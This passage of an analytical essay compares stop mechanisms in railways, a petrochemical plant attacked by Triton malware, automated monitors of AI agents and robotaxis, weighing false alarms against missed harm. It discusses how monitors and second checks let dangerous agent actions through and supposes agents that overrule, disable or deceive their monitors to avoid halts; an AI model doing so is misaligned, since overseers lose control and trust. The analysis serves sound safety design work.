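The operator, PKP PLK, promised in 2023 to replace its analogue radios faster, but progress has been slow. In January 2025 Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the company was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could support a stop signal that was harder to fake (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). PKP PLK had not yet begun studying whether such a signal was feasible, and the train companies would have to agree to it. Poland can switch the analogue signal off completely only when digital radio is running. The ministry reported digital equipment on about 1,600 km of line and a project to cover about 13,800 km, but it could not give a completion date because of a dispute with the contractor over the schedule. Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that tests on that line were due to start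 in August 2026.

The authorities have relied on catching offenders. The Białystok police dismissed their officer within days, and a court ordered both suspects held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded* (2025) reports that by 2025 their trial had finished and they were awaiting a verdict, facing prison terms of three and a half years and one and a half years.

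The Wrocław man was harder to catch. The stops there began in March 2024, and officers arrested him only on 3 April 2025, when they caught him trying to stop another train. ABW credits several agencies with helping to find him. One Hackaday reader suggested keeping the signal open and building a network of receivers to locate whoever sends it, which would also direct rescuers to a genuine emergency. The services already try to trace every false signal, but a persistent offender can still stay free for a year, as happened in Wrocław.

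Digital radio should make false alarms much rarer. PKP PLK says the system protects communications from eavesdropping and outside interference. But Combik warns that trains also brake when they lose the digital connection, and that one control point serves far more trains than an analogue signal can reach. An attacker could therefore stop trains by cutting the connection, without forging a stop order. In October 2022, saboteurs halted trains across northern Germany for about three hours by cutting two cables that carried the country's digital rail radio. The connection can also fail without an attack. On 23 June 2026, a failure of the same kind of radio stopped trains throughout Germany for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026).

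An AI agent that halts whenever it loses contact with its operator would have the same weakness. Signing stop orders would keep strangers from forging them, but anyone who could block the agent's connection could still stop it and every other agent using that connection.

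## The Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's shutdown system, 2017

In 2017, intruders gained access to the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Unlike the people who halted Polish trains by radio, who could do little else with their radios, these intruders could potentially do far worse than stop the plant. They stopped it twice, apparently by accident, and the second stop led to their discovery.

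### What the controllers do

A chemical plant has an ordinary control system, which runs the process, and a safety system, which stops it when conditions become dangerous. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, safety controllers can cut off the flow or heating of a gas, or stop rotating machinery. They also prevent the ordinary system from continuing to run the process. Engineers call such a stop a trip. E&E News, which identified the attacked plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, compares the controllers to a household circuit breaker because they act without anyone's approval.

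Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on every decision. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes it out of service, so a single faulty processor can't shut down the plant by mistake or prevent a necessary shutdown. If all three fail, the controller can still put the equipment into a safe state.

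### Two trips

The intruders entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. On 29 May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), they installed a back door on the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a key switch that blocked changes to its program unless set to "program", and staff had left at least six switches in that position. This allowed the intruders to load malware, later named Triton, that let them read and replace the controllers' code.

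In early June the intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller, which detected a fault within minutes and tripped, causing a week-long shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later trip, blames Schneider for missing the attack. He says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the company examined the controller and diagnosed a mechanical fault. Schneider replies that the plant's staff had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that disconnecting the power had wiped their memory. It found the parts in working order and returned them. In both accounts, the plant restarted while the intruders were still in its network.

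The attackers ran their programs several more times over the next two months. Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators saw safety alarms on their screens but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers tripped. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The controllers had stopped because the program code on their processors no longer matched. This time the staff suspected an attack. They found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company, discovered the Triton files. The plant took ten days to return to normal.

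The halt exposed the intruders but did not remove them. When the company began texting login codes, the intruders changed the phone numbers in its contact lists to receive the codes themselves. In 2018 FireEye, the American security firm that Petro Rabigh had hired, concluded with high confidence that a Russian government research institute had supported the intrusion. The US later imposed sanctions on the institute and charged one of its programmers, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022).

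### What the intruders could have done

An intruder with this access could shut down the plant when nothing was wrong. According to TechTarget, FireEye wrote in its original analysis that a halt command or deliberately flawed code would have been enough. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, describes two more dangerous uses of Triton. An intruder could reprogram the controllers to ignore unsafe conditions, so that they would not stop the plant in the next real emergency. Or the intruder could do this and also cause an emergency through the ordinary control system. Gutmanis says the worst case at Petro Rabigh was an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

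FireEye judged with "moderate confidence" that the intruders tripped the plant by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs. Tripwire explains that the intruders had already reached the ordinary control system and could have shut the plant down from there, but they went on to attack the safety controllers. They also kept trying to load working code after earlier attempts failed. Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant, told Dark Reading (2018) that anyone who just wants to shut down a plant has easier ways to do it.

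This is good evidence that the intruders wanted to do more than halt the plant, but it does not show that they could have caused an explosion. Mike Assante, writing for the security training organisation SANS, asked where the matching tool for the ordinary control system was, and suggested that the plant might have been a test site. Dragos never received the files containing the intruders' replacement instructions, so it could not determine what those instructions would have done.

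Dragos considers triggering a needless shutdown the easiest and most likely attack on a safety system, and causing physical damage much harder. To cause damage, the intruder must know which failures would be disastrous at that plant, and probably can't learn this through hacking alone. The plant may also have protections that no hacker can reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and barriers to contain spills.

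### What a trip costs

Idaho National Laboratory puts the revenue lost in August at about $938,000, which is almost certainly far too low. The Saudi financial news site Argaam reports that the company's revenue was 24.7 billion riyals for the first nine months of 2017, or about $24 million a day, so the laboratory's figure is less than an hour's sales. The laboratory may have mistaken the units in the company's accounts. A loss of 938 million riyals would be about $250 million, close to ten days' sales.

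Lost sales overstate the damage, because a plant that isn't running doesn't use crude oil. Gross profit, which is sales minus the cost of production, is a better measure. According to Argaam's *Petro Rabigh’s Q3 widely beat estimates on higher margins*, gross profit reached a record 1.1 billion riyals in the quarter that included the August halt. If the company earned all of this in the 82 days it ran normally, another ten days would have brought in about 134 million riyals, or $36 million. The same method gives about $14 million for the week lost in June. The true losses may be lower, because only part of the complex stopped, according to E&E News, or higher, because some production costs continue during a halt.

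The August estimate is well within the range of the company's own figures for other unplanned stoppages:

- In 2014, a failure in an air supply unit cut profits by $8 million, according to Suratman (2014), in *Saudi Arabia’s Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex*.
- In 2016, a turbine fault led the company to shut its ethane cracker, which makes an ingredient of plastics. The energy publication MEES reports an expected cost of about $93 million.
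- In 2013, a power and steam failure cost about $67 million in repairs and lost profits, according to MEES.

The 2013 power failure shows that an abrupt stop can damage a plant as well as halt production. Power returned the same day, but some of the cracker's furnaces were damaged. MEES reports that the company restarted its basic units after 13 days and did not expect the cracker to reach full capacity until October. A safety trip should be gentler than a power failure because engineers have planned how the equipment will stop. Neither trip in 2017 caused physical damage.

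Restarting a plant takes time even after the fault has gone. When Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands failed in August 2020, staff restarted units the same evening, but the full restart was expected to take a few days, during which the plant burned off gas (Cambeiro and Lazic, 2020). Restarting can also be dangerous. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance.

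When an attack causes a shutdown, the owner also risks restarting the plant with a safety system that no longer works. Petro Rabigh unknowingly took this risk in June. In August, the investigators feared that the intruders had left hidden code that would activate if they lost their connection to the plant. Such doubts can make the shutdown last much longer than an ordinary one, because the owner has to confirm that the safety system can be trusted as well as repair whatever stopped the plant.

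### Comparing a halt with sabotage

Suppose a halt costs $36 million and an explosion would cost $1 billion, not counting deaths. The $1 billion figure and the probabilities below are invented.

| What the intruder does | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the plant | Certain halt | $36 million |
| Disables the safety system for two months | 1 in 60 chance of a real emergency × $1 billion | $17 million |
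| Disables it for a year | 1 in 10 chance of a real emergency × $1 billion | $100 million |
| Disables it and tries to cause an explosion | 1 in 10 chance of success × $1 billion | $100 million |

The second and third rows assume one emergency every ten years that only these controllers could stop. On these figures, disabling the safety system does more damage on average than a halt only if it goes unnoticed for more than about four months. An intruder who causes an emergency doesn't have to wait for one, and needs only a 3.6% chance of success to do more damage on average than a halt.

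Petro Rabigh is therefore the strongest case so far for the argument that attackers who can stop a system could usually do more harm. By the formula from the first section, protecting the plant only against needless trips would have saved nothing if the intruders had more than a 3.6% chance of causing the explosion. Even if they had preferred a halt, they could have caused one through the ordinary control system. A halt also made the owner look for a cause, so it was a poor choice for intruders who wanted to keep their access.

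The argument is weaker for less skilled attackers, who might be able to trip the plant but not sabotage it. They may not need to send a halt command, because MITRE notes that operators who discover a problem with a safety system may have to shut down under their own rules. That would suit an attacker who wanted only to disrupt production.

### Separating the stop from everything else

At Petro Rabigh, the connection that let the intruders stop the plant also let them do worse, by reprogramming the safety controllers. Turning the controllers' key switches to "run" would have blocked arbitrary changes to their instructions. Dragos also describes a firewall that lets the ordinary control system read data from the safety controllers but not reprogram them. But engineers must then go to the safety workstation in person to change the program. Sharing a network is cheaper and more convenient, and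 the safety standards of the time allowed it, according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018).

An intruder who reached a channel that could only shut the plant down could do no more than the people in Poland who stopped trains by radio. But a false stop may cost a chemical plant tens of millions of dollars, while most of the trains were delayed only minutes, so a plant has much more reason than a railway to keep strangers away from its stop channel.

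Separation is still worthwhile because, on the figures above, one explosion would cost an owner as much as about 28 needless trips. For an AI agent, separation would mean that access to change the agent's instructions doesn't include access to change its monitor, and vice versa. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent might prefer to disable its stop button, as the Triton intruders apparently wanted to disable the plant's safety system. An agent that is indifferent to being stopped won't repair the button unless asked, so its owner needs to test that the button still works.

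### What a halt can reveal

A halt can expose an attack only if somebody investigates it properly. A mechanical explanation must have seemed plausible in June, given the plant's earlier stoppages. Jeffries and colleagues write that the company consulted security specialists only after repeated failures. Frequent harmless stops make operators less likely to investigate each one, which helps attackers hide.

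If Schneider is right that removing the processors erased their memory, the first step in diagnosing the June trip destroyed the best chance of finding its cause. The owner of an AI agent could make the same mistake by clearing the agent's history to get it working again. After an unexplained stop, it would be safer to copy the agent's files and records before restarting it.

The August trip also shows a danger in letting an agent resist stops that seem unnecessary. No gas was leaking and nothing was overheating, so the trip looked like a false alarm. An AI agent running the plant with permission to overrule false alarms might reasonably have kept it going. The intruders would then have had more time to disable the safety system. The owner did not want the halt, but on the figures above it was worth its $36 million cost if it cut the chance of an explosion by at least 3.6 percentage points.

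## False alarms from automated monitors of AI models

The shutdown that exposed the intruders at Petro Rabigh had a real cause, although it looked like a false alarm. By contrast, most alarms from the automated monitors that AI companies run on their models may be false, because the monitors check a vast amount of harmless work to find a few dangerous requests.

Most of these monitors are classifiers, AI programs that sort text or actions into categories such as harmless and harmful. The safety filters that malware authors try to set off are one example. A classifier can also mistake ordinary work for a threat when nobody is trying to set it off. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

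### Alarms on single requests

A filter for a narrow subject can have a very low rate of false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where its verdicts did not reach users, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. At a million requests a day, the earlier version would refuse 3,800 and the new one 500. Some of those 500 refusals would be correct, so the share of requests that the new system wrongly flags must be below 0.05%.

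More people ask chatbots about software faults and blood tests than about nerve agents. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, again counting both correct and false alarms. If a typical session had 20 requests, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request, or five times the rate in the weapons trial.

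Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. The company made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, it blocked almost everything at first because building a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology alarms by about 85% in testing.

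False alarms in coding became more common after the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably adds little protection against that danger. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters are not meant to block uses such as debugging and log analysis, but *False Positives*, a news report on the July relaunch, quotes a Reddit user who complained that the filters "trigger on far too many tasks". Such complaints are poor evidence of the overall rate of false alarms, since people whose work runs smoothly seldom post about it.

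OpenAI has also accepted more false alarms in exchange for security. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and can inconvenience harmless users. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), Vaughan had already found dozens of reports of false alarms from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

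### What happens after an alarm

The company can refuse the request, hold it for another check, or pass it to a weaker model.

A refusal may do little harm in a chat, where the user can rephrase the question, but it can do much more when nobody is watching. In Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude agents on Anthropic's computers, Anthropic ends the refused turn and leaves the session idle. If a mistaken refusal happens at one in the morning and the owner checks at eight, seven hours of work are lost.

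With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds the reply while it runs another automated check, then either continues or withholds the content. The user can choose to retry on a faster, less capable model. An account that sends many requests that look risky may temporarily face these checks on every request, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. A security researcher whose work repeatedly sets off false alarms could therefore face delays on unrelated requests too.

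Fable 5 used the third method. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice. But according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and dropped the secrecy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. If users cannot see that a filter has acted, they cannot report its mistakes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even with visible switching, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered in its place.

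Switching to a weaker model usually costs much less than halting. Suppose a halt wastes a job worth $50, while the weaker model completes the same job nine times out of ten. A false alarm then costs $5 on average instead of $50. The cost can grow in a long conversation, because the user stays on the weaker model until they switch back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that the conversation may then return to the weaker model if the text that caused the alarm is still there, as happened with Claude's test string.

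This method works only when the danger comes from the stronger model's greater ability. When causing harm requires Fable 5's skill, sending the request to Opus 4.8 removes most of the danger. But if an agent is about to delete the wrong database, a weaker model can delete it just as easily, so the monitor has to block the deletion.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a tiny error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and ten of them are truly harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

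- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Only about one alarm in 102 is genuine. If every alarm halts a task, the company stops about 101 harmless tasks for each harmful one, so halting is worthwhile only if preventing one harm outweighs the damage from about 101 false halts.

In the earlier example of coding agents, which used invented prices, a restart costs $50 and a leaked password costs $5,000. False halts would cost $50,000 a day and the monitor would prevent $49,500 of damage, so the company would be slightly better off without it. If the company responded to alarms by switching to a weaker model instead of halting the agent, at $5 per false alarm, the false alarms would cost only $5,000 a day. The monitor would then be well worth having, provided the weaker model could not leak the password.

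Catching the last 1% of harmful tasks would barely change this result, because it would stop one more harmful task every ten days. Halving the false-positive rate would prevent 500 false halts a day. The share of requests that are harmful matters even more. If the company used the same monitor on 10,000 requests to write software that breaks into computers, and 100 of them were harmful, the monitor would raise 99 true alarms and about ten false ones. A monitor that works well on a risky type of request can therefore still work badly on everything else.

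### Alarms on long tasks

A monitor may check every step an agent takes, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one over 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To reduce that to 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one step in 20,000.

The best published figures for a monitor of this kind come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks potentially damaging commands before they run, but not file reads or edits to the project's own code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic staff. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

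If every false alarm ended the task and the agent had to start again, the losses would grow very quickly with the length of the task. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per step, a 200-step task would take about 307 steps on average, including those in abandoned attempts, and a 1,000-step task would take about 13,500.

Anthropic avoids this by blocking the action without stopping the agent. The agent is given the classifier's reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. False alarms add less than one step on average to a 200-step task. The session stops only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, when a person takes over or, if no one is available, the program ends.

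These calculations assume that false alarms occur at random, but real ones tend to cluster. An agent repairing a login system may set off the classifier repeatedly because its work involves passwords, while an agent tidying a spreadsheet may never do so. Clustering means that fewer tasks suffer a false alarm than the formula predicts, but those that do suffer several. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if each had a random 0.4% chance, but they could be quite likely for the agent repairing the login system, and starting again would not help.

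### Thresholds, second checks and reviewers

A classifier usually gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more harm. Suppose that in the million-task example a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the share of harm caught from 99% to 80%. Each day, the company avoids 800 false halts and lets 1.9 more harmful tasks through. The higher threshold is better if each harm costs less than about 420 false halts. If the harm is a leaked password, the monitor loses money at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it prevents $40,000 of damage a day at a cost of $10,000. For a harm as bad as the loss of a whole company's data, the lower threshold would be better.

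A second check can clear many false alarms before anything halts. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a first check that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of requests to a classifier that uses more, and the two together refuse 0.05% of all requests. The first check can be oversensitive because its alarms lead only to another check.

Adding the second check can only let more harmful items through, because it can release items the first check flagged but cannot find any that the first check missed. In Claude Code, it reduces the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured the latter on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the 17% represents about nine actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second check would prevent about 810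 false blocks in every 10,000 actions and let one more dangerous action through. When a false block only forces a retry, that dangerous action could easily do more damage than the 810 retries.

People could review the alarms instead. In the million-task example, reviewing 1,010 alarms a day at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. At $60 an hour, this would cost about $5,050, far less than the $50,000 lost to false halts. But the flagged tasks would have to wait for review, and the reviewers would have to stay alert through about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

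### Voting, and why the checks share mistakes

A company could also run three checks and halt only when at least two agree, much as the processors in Petro Rabigh's safety controllers vote. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more do so together is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = about 0.0003, or 0.03%

If each also misses 1% of harmful tasks, voting cuts misses to 0.03% too. The price is three times as much checking.

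The benefit shrinks quickly when the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each check's errors come from cases that fool all three. For a million tasks, ten of them harmful, the results are:

| Arrangement | False halts | Harmful tasks stopped | False halts per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check with 1% errors | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Two of three must agree, independent errors | 298 | 10.0 | 30 |
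| Two of three must agree, half of errors shared | 5,075 | 9.95 | 510 |

Checks of AI behaviour are likely to make the same mistakes. Developers often train them on similar examples based on the same written rules, and may build them from related models. The checks may also lack the same information. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, and keeps out any text planted in the results. But it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up. Three copies with the same restriction could all raise the same false alarm.

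Even people and classifiers can make the same mistakes. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands and the testers blocked 143. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but they caught six. Some of the commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. The experiment measured missed dangers rather than false alarms, but harmless work that looks suspicious could also fool both people and classifiers.

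Developers can make checks more independent by having them examine different things. The first check in Cunningham and colleagues' system is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The second is a separate model that reads the text. On attempts to get round the filters, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and a text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. But a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents the model usually lacks. The probe in this system also raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

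### How nuclear power counts its trips

Nuclear reactors also rely on voting. A typical reactor has several separate sensors for each dangerous condition, and its protection system stops the reactor only when at least two detect it. The system also measures different quantities, such as pressure, temperature and the flow of neutrons. Designers still cannot assume that the sensors are completely independent, because a calibration error can affect every gauge of the same type.

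The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts each reactor's unplanned emergency stops, called scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year if the reactor runs 80% of the time. A reactor with more than three in that period gets extra inspections. The count includes automatic and manual scrams, whether or not the reactor needed to stop. The commission treats frequent scrams as a safety problem as well as a loss of electricity, because each one disturbs the plant and makes it depend on its safety equipment.

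A reactor that has three scrams (emergency shutdowns) in 7,000 hours has one about every 2,300 hours. A coding agent that took one checked action a minute, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, would be falsely blocked about every four hours. But a block that costs ten cents in extra computing is far cheaper than a scram. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stayed off for a day would lose $960,000 of electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour.

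| Over 7,000 hours (invented costs) | False blocks or scrams | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retries after each block | 1,680 | $0.10 | $168 |
| Agent loses its task after each block | 1,680 | $50 | $84,000 |
| Reactor at the commission's limit | 3 | $960,000 | $2.9 million |

AI companies have no common measure like the commission's. They publish rates for requests, sessions or actions, and often combine correct alarms with false ones. To measure the effect of false alarms, an owner would need to know how many harmless tasks failed or finished late because of them.

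### When people stop paying attention

False alarms can also lead people to ignore a monitor or switch it off. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve any command that might be risky. Most of these commands were safe, so the requests were much like alarms from a monitor with a very high false-positive rate. Users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them turned off.

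Approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly everything is safe, but people also stop noticing the exceptions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests they do pay attention to some requests.

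A sensitive monitor can therefore stop less harm than a less sensitive one. Suppose that staff in the million-task example must confirm each alarm before a task is halted. The sensitive monitor raises 1,010 alarms, and if staff catch 13.6% of the real threats among them, they stop 1.3 harmful tasks a day. With the higher threshold, the monitor raises 208 alarms, eight of them real. If staff take these alarms seriously and recognise 90% of the real ones, they stop 7.2 harmful tasks a day.

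The effect of loosening a monitor also depends on how people do it. Anthropic consulted experts and retrained its biology classifier to cut false alarms while still blocking research that could help someone make a weapon. A developer tired of interruptions is more likely to switch off every check. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have been doing different work, so the monitor in auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

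### What indifference adds

Nearly all of the losses from false alarms would occur whether or not the agent was indifferent to shutdown, because the monitor works from outside the agent. An agent that resisted could avoid some false halts, but only by overriding, disabling or deceiving its monitor.

Suppose that agents in the million-task example could overrule the monitor, and did so for 90% of false alarms and half of the true ones. An agent that a hacker has misled, or that has bad goals, may be just as confident in overruling an alarm as one that has done nothing wrong. The company would avoid 900 false halts but allow about five more harmful tasks, or one for every 180 false halts avoided. On the earlier figures, raising the threshold lets through only one more harmful task for every 420 false halts avoided, and it leaves the company in control of the monitor. If an agent has good evidence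 that an alarm is false, its developers can give that evidence to the second check without letting the agent overrule the monitor.

Indifference to being stopped costs something when an agent could have avoided a false alarm by making a small sacrifice to look less suspicious, because an indifferent agent won't make that sacrifice. If a tenth of the 1,000 false halts were avoidable this way, at $50 each, indifference would cost the company $5,000 a day, or half a cent per task across a million tasks.

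Blocking single actions further reduces the harm from false alarms. When the classifier blocks a neutral agent's command, the agent still has a reason to find a permitted way to do its work, because finding one helps however long the agent runs. But if a third block in a row ends the session, and the agent's designers count that as shutdown, the agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid that block.

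## Robotaxis that stop in the road

Robotaxis test the assumption that an AI system is safe once it has halted, because a stopped car may block an ambulance. A coding agent whose session ends after too many blocked commands only leaves unfinished work on a disk. In most of the cases below, the cars stopped themselves because of uncertainty or a failure in their software, so the cases show the harm a halt can do but not how a shutdown-indifferent agent behaves.

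Engineers call a system fail-safe if it does no harm when it stops, like a bench saw that loses power. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, must keep working through a fault because stopping would be dangerous. A car falls between the two, since it can stop almost anywhere but some places are much safer than others.

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this name overstates the safety of the stop, because the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and a safer option may exist. A car stopped at the kerb or in a traffic lane can meet the definition.

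### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco showed that anyone could stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that an anonymous group, Safe Street Rebel, did this dozens of times over a few months. The car flashed its lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, a technician also had to come and reset it. On 8 July, Mission Local watched four members set out on bicycles at about 9:30 p.m. and reach their third and last car at 10:40.

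The effect on service was small. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 100 cars in the city at a time, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had up to 300 at night. None of these reports mentions an injury or how long a typical car stood still. Neither company explained to reporters why a cone could disable its cars. In August, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

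Preventing these stops might have saved the companies nearly all of what the stops cost them. Someone who can touch a car can also damage it, and people in San Francisco had already burned rental scooters and thrown others into the bay. But Safe Street Rebel wanted a funny picture of an expensive machine disabled by a cone, and its members probably would not have turned to arson if the trick had stopped working.

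Preventing these stops would have been dangerous, though, because the car would have had to drive with an object on its bonnet and people close by, or pull away when someone approached with a cone. Even a neutral agent might do either, because a cone is not its official stop signal. Injuring one pedestrian could easily cost more than years of technicians' visits.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

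The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition with the woman still underneath. According to Koopman, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, then stopped because her body was making a wheel slip. It might otherwise have continued for 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. When rescuers arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car still while they freed her. Cruise later confirmed the side-impact error and the 20-foot distance.

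Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise's designers to favour pulling over quickly. Over six months, the city's police and fire departments had counted 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with rescue work, some by staying stopped and others by driving through emergency tape or over hoses.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-minute wait delays 20 vehicles, and that an hour's delay costs the occupants of each vehicle $30 in lost time. The wait costs $10. If dragging someone does $10 million of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds one in a million. Even an hour's wait, at $600, would be worthwhile if the chance exceeded about one in 17,000. Waiting might not be worthwhile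 if an ambulance were stuck behind the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise halted its driverless service, recalled 950 cars, and later cut 24% of its workforce. Fortune (2024) reports that the company at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman. Koopman thinks this lack of candour, more than the crash, led to the service's shutdown.

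### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that staff fell behind. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, which can cut cars off from remote staff.

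The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Republic World (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet, across five metropolitan areas, at just over 2,500 cars, so the SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car by hand.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The authority mentioned no injuries, but a 40-minute delay could easily kill a patient.

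Waymo paused its service and resumed it the next day. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or how many cars it had for each remote worker. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts, so they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It has also trained more hotline staff and begun ranking problems by urgency.

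California adopted new rules in April, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. In one earlier case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. Companies must also give responders a way to override the car and report immobilised cars. If officials close off an emergency area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, which works only if the cars can still receive messages and drive.

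### Wuhan

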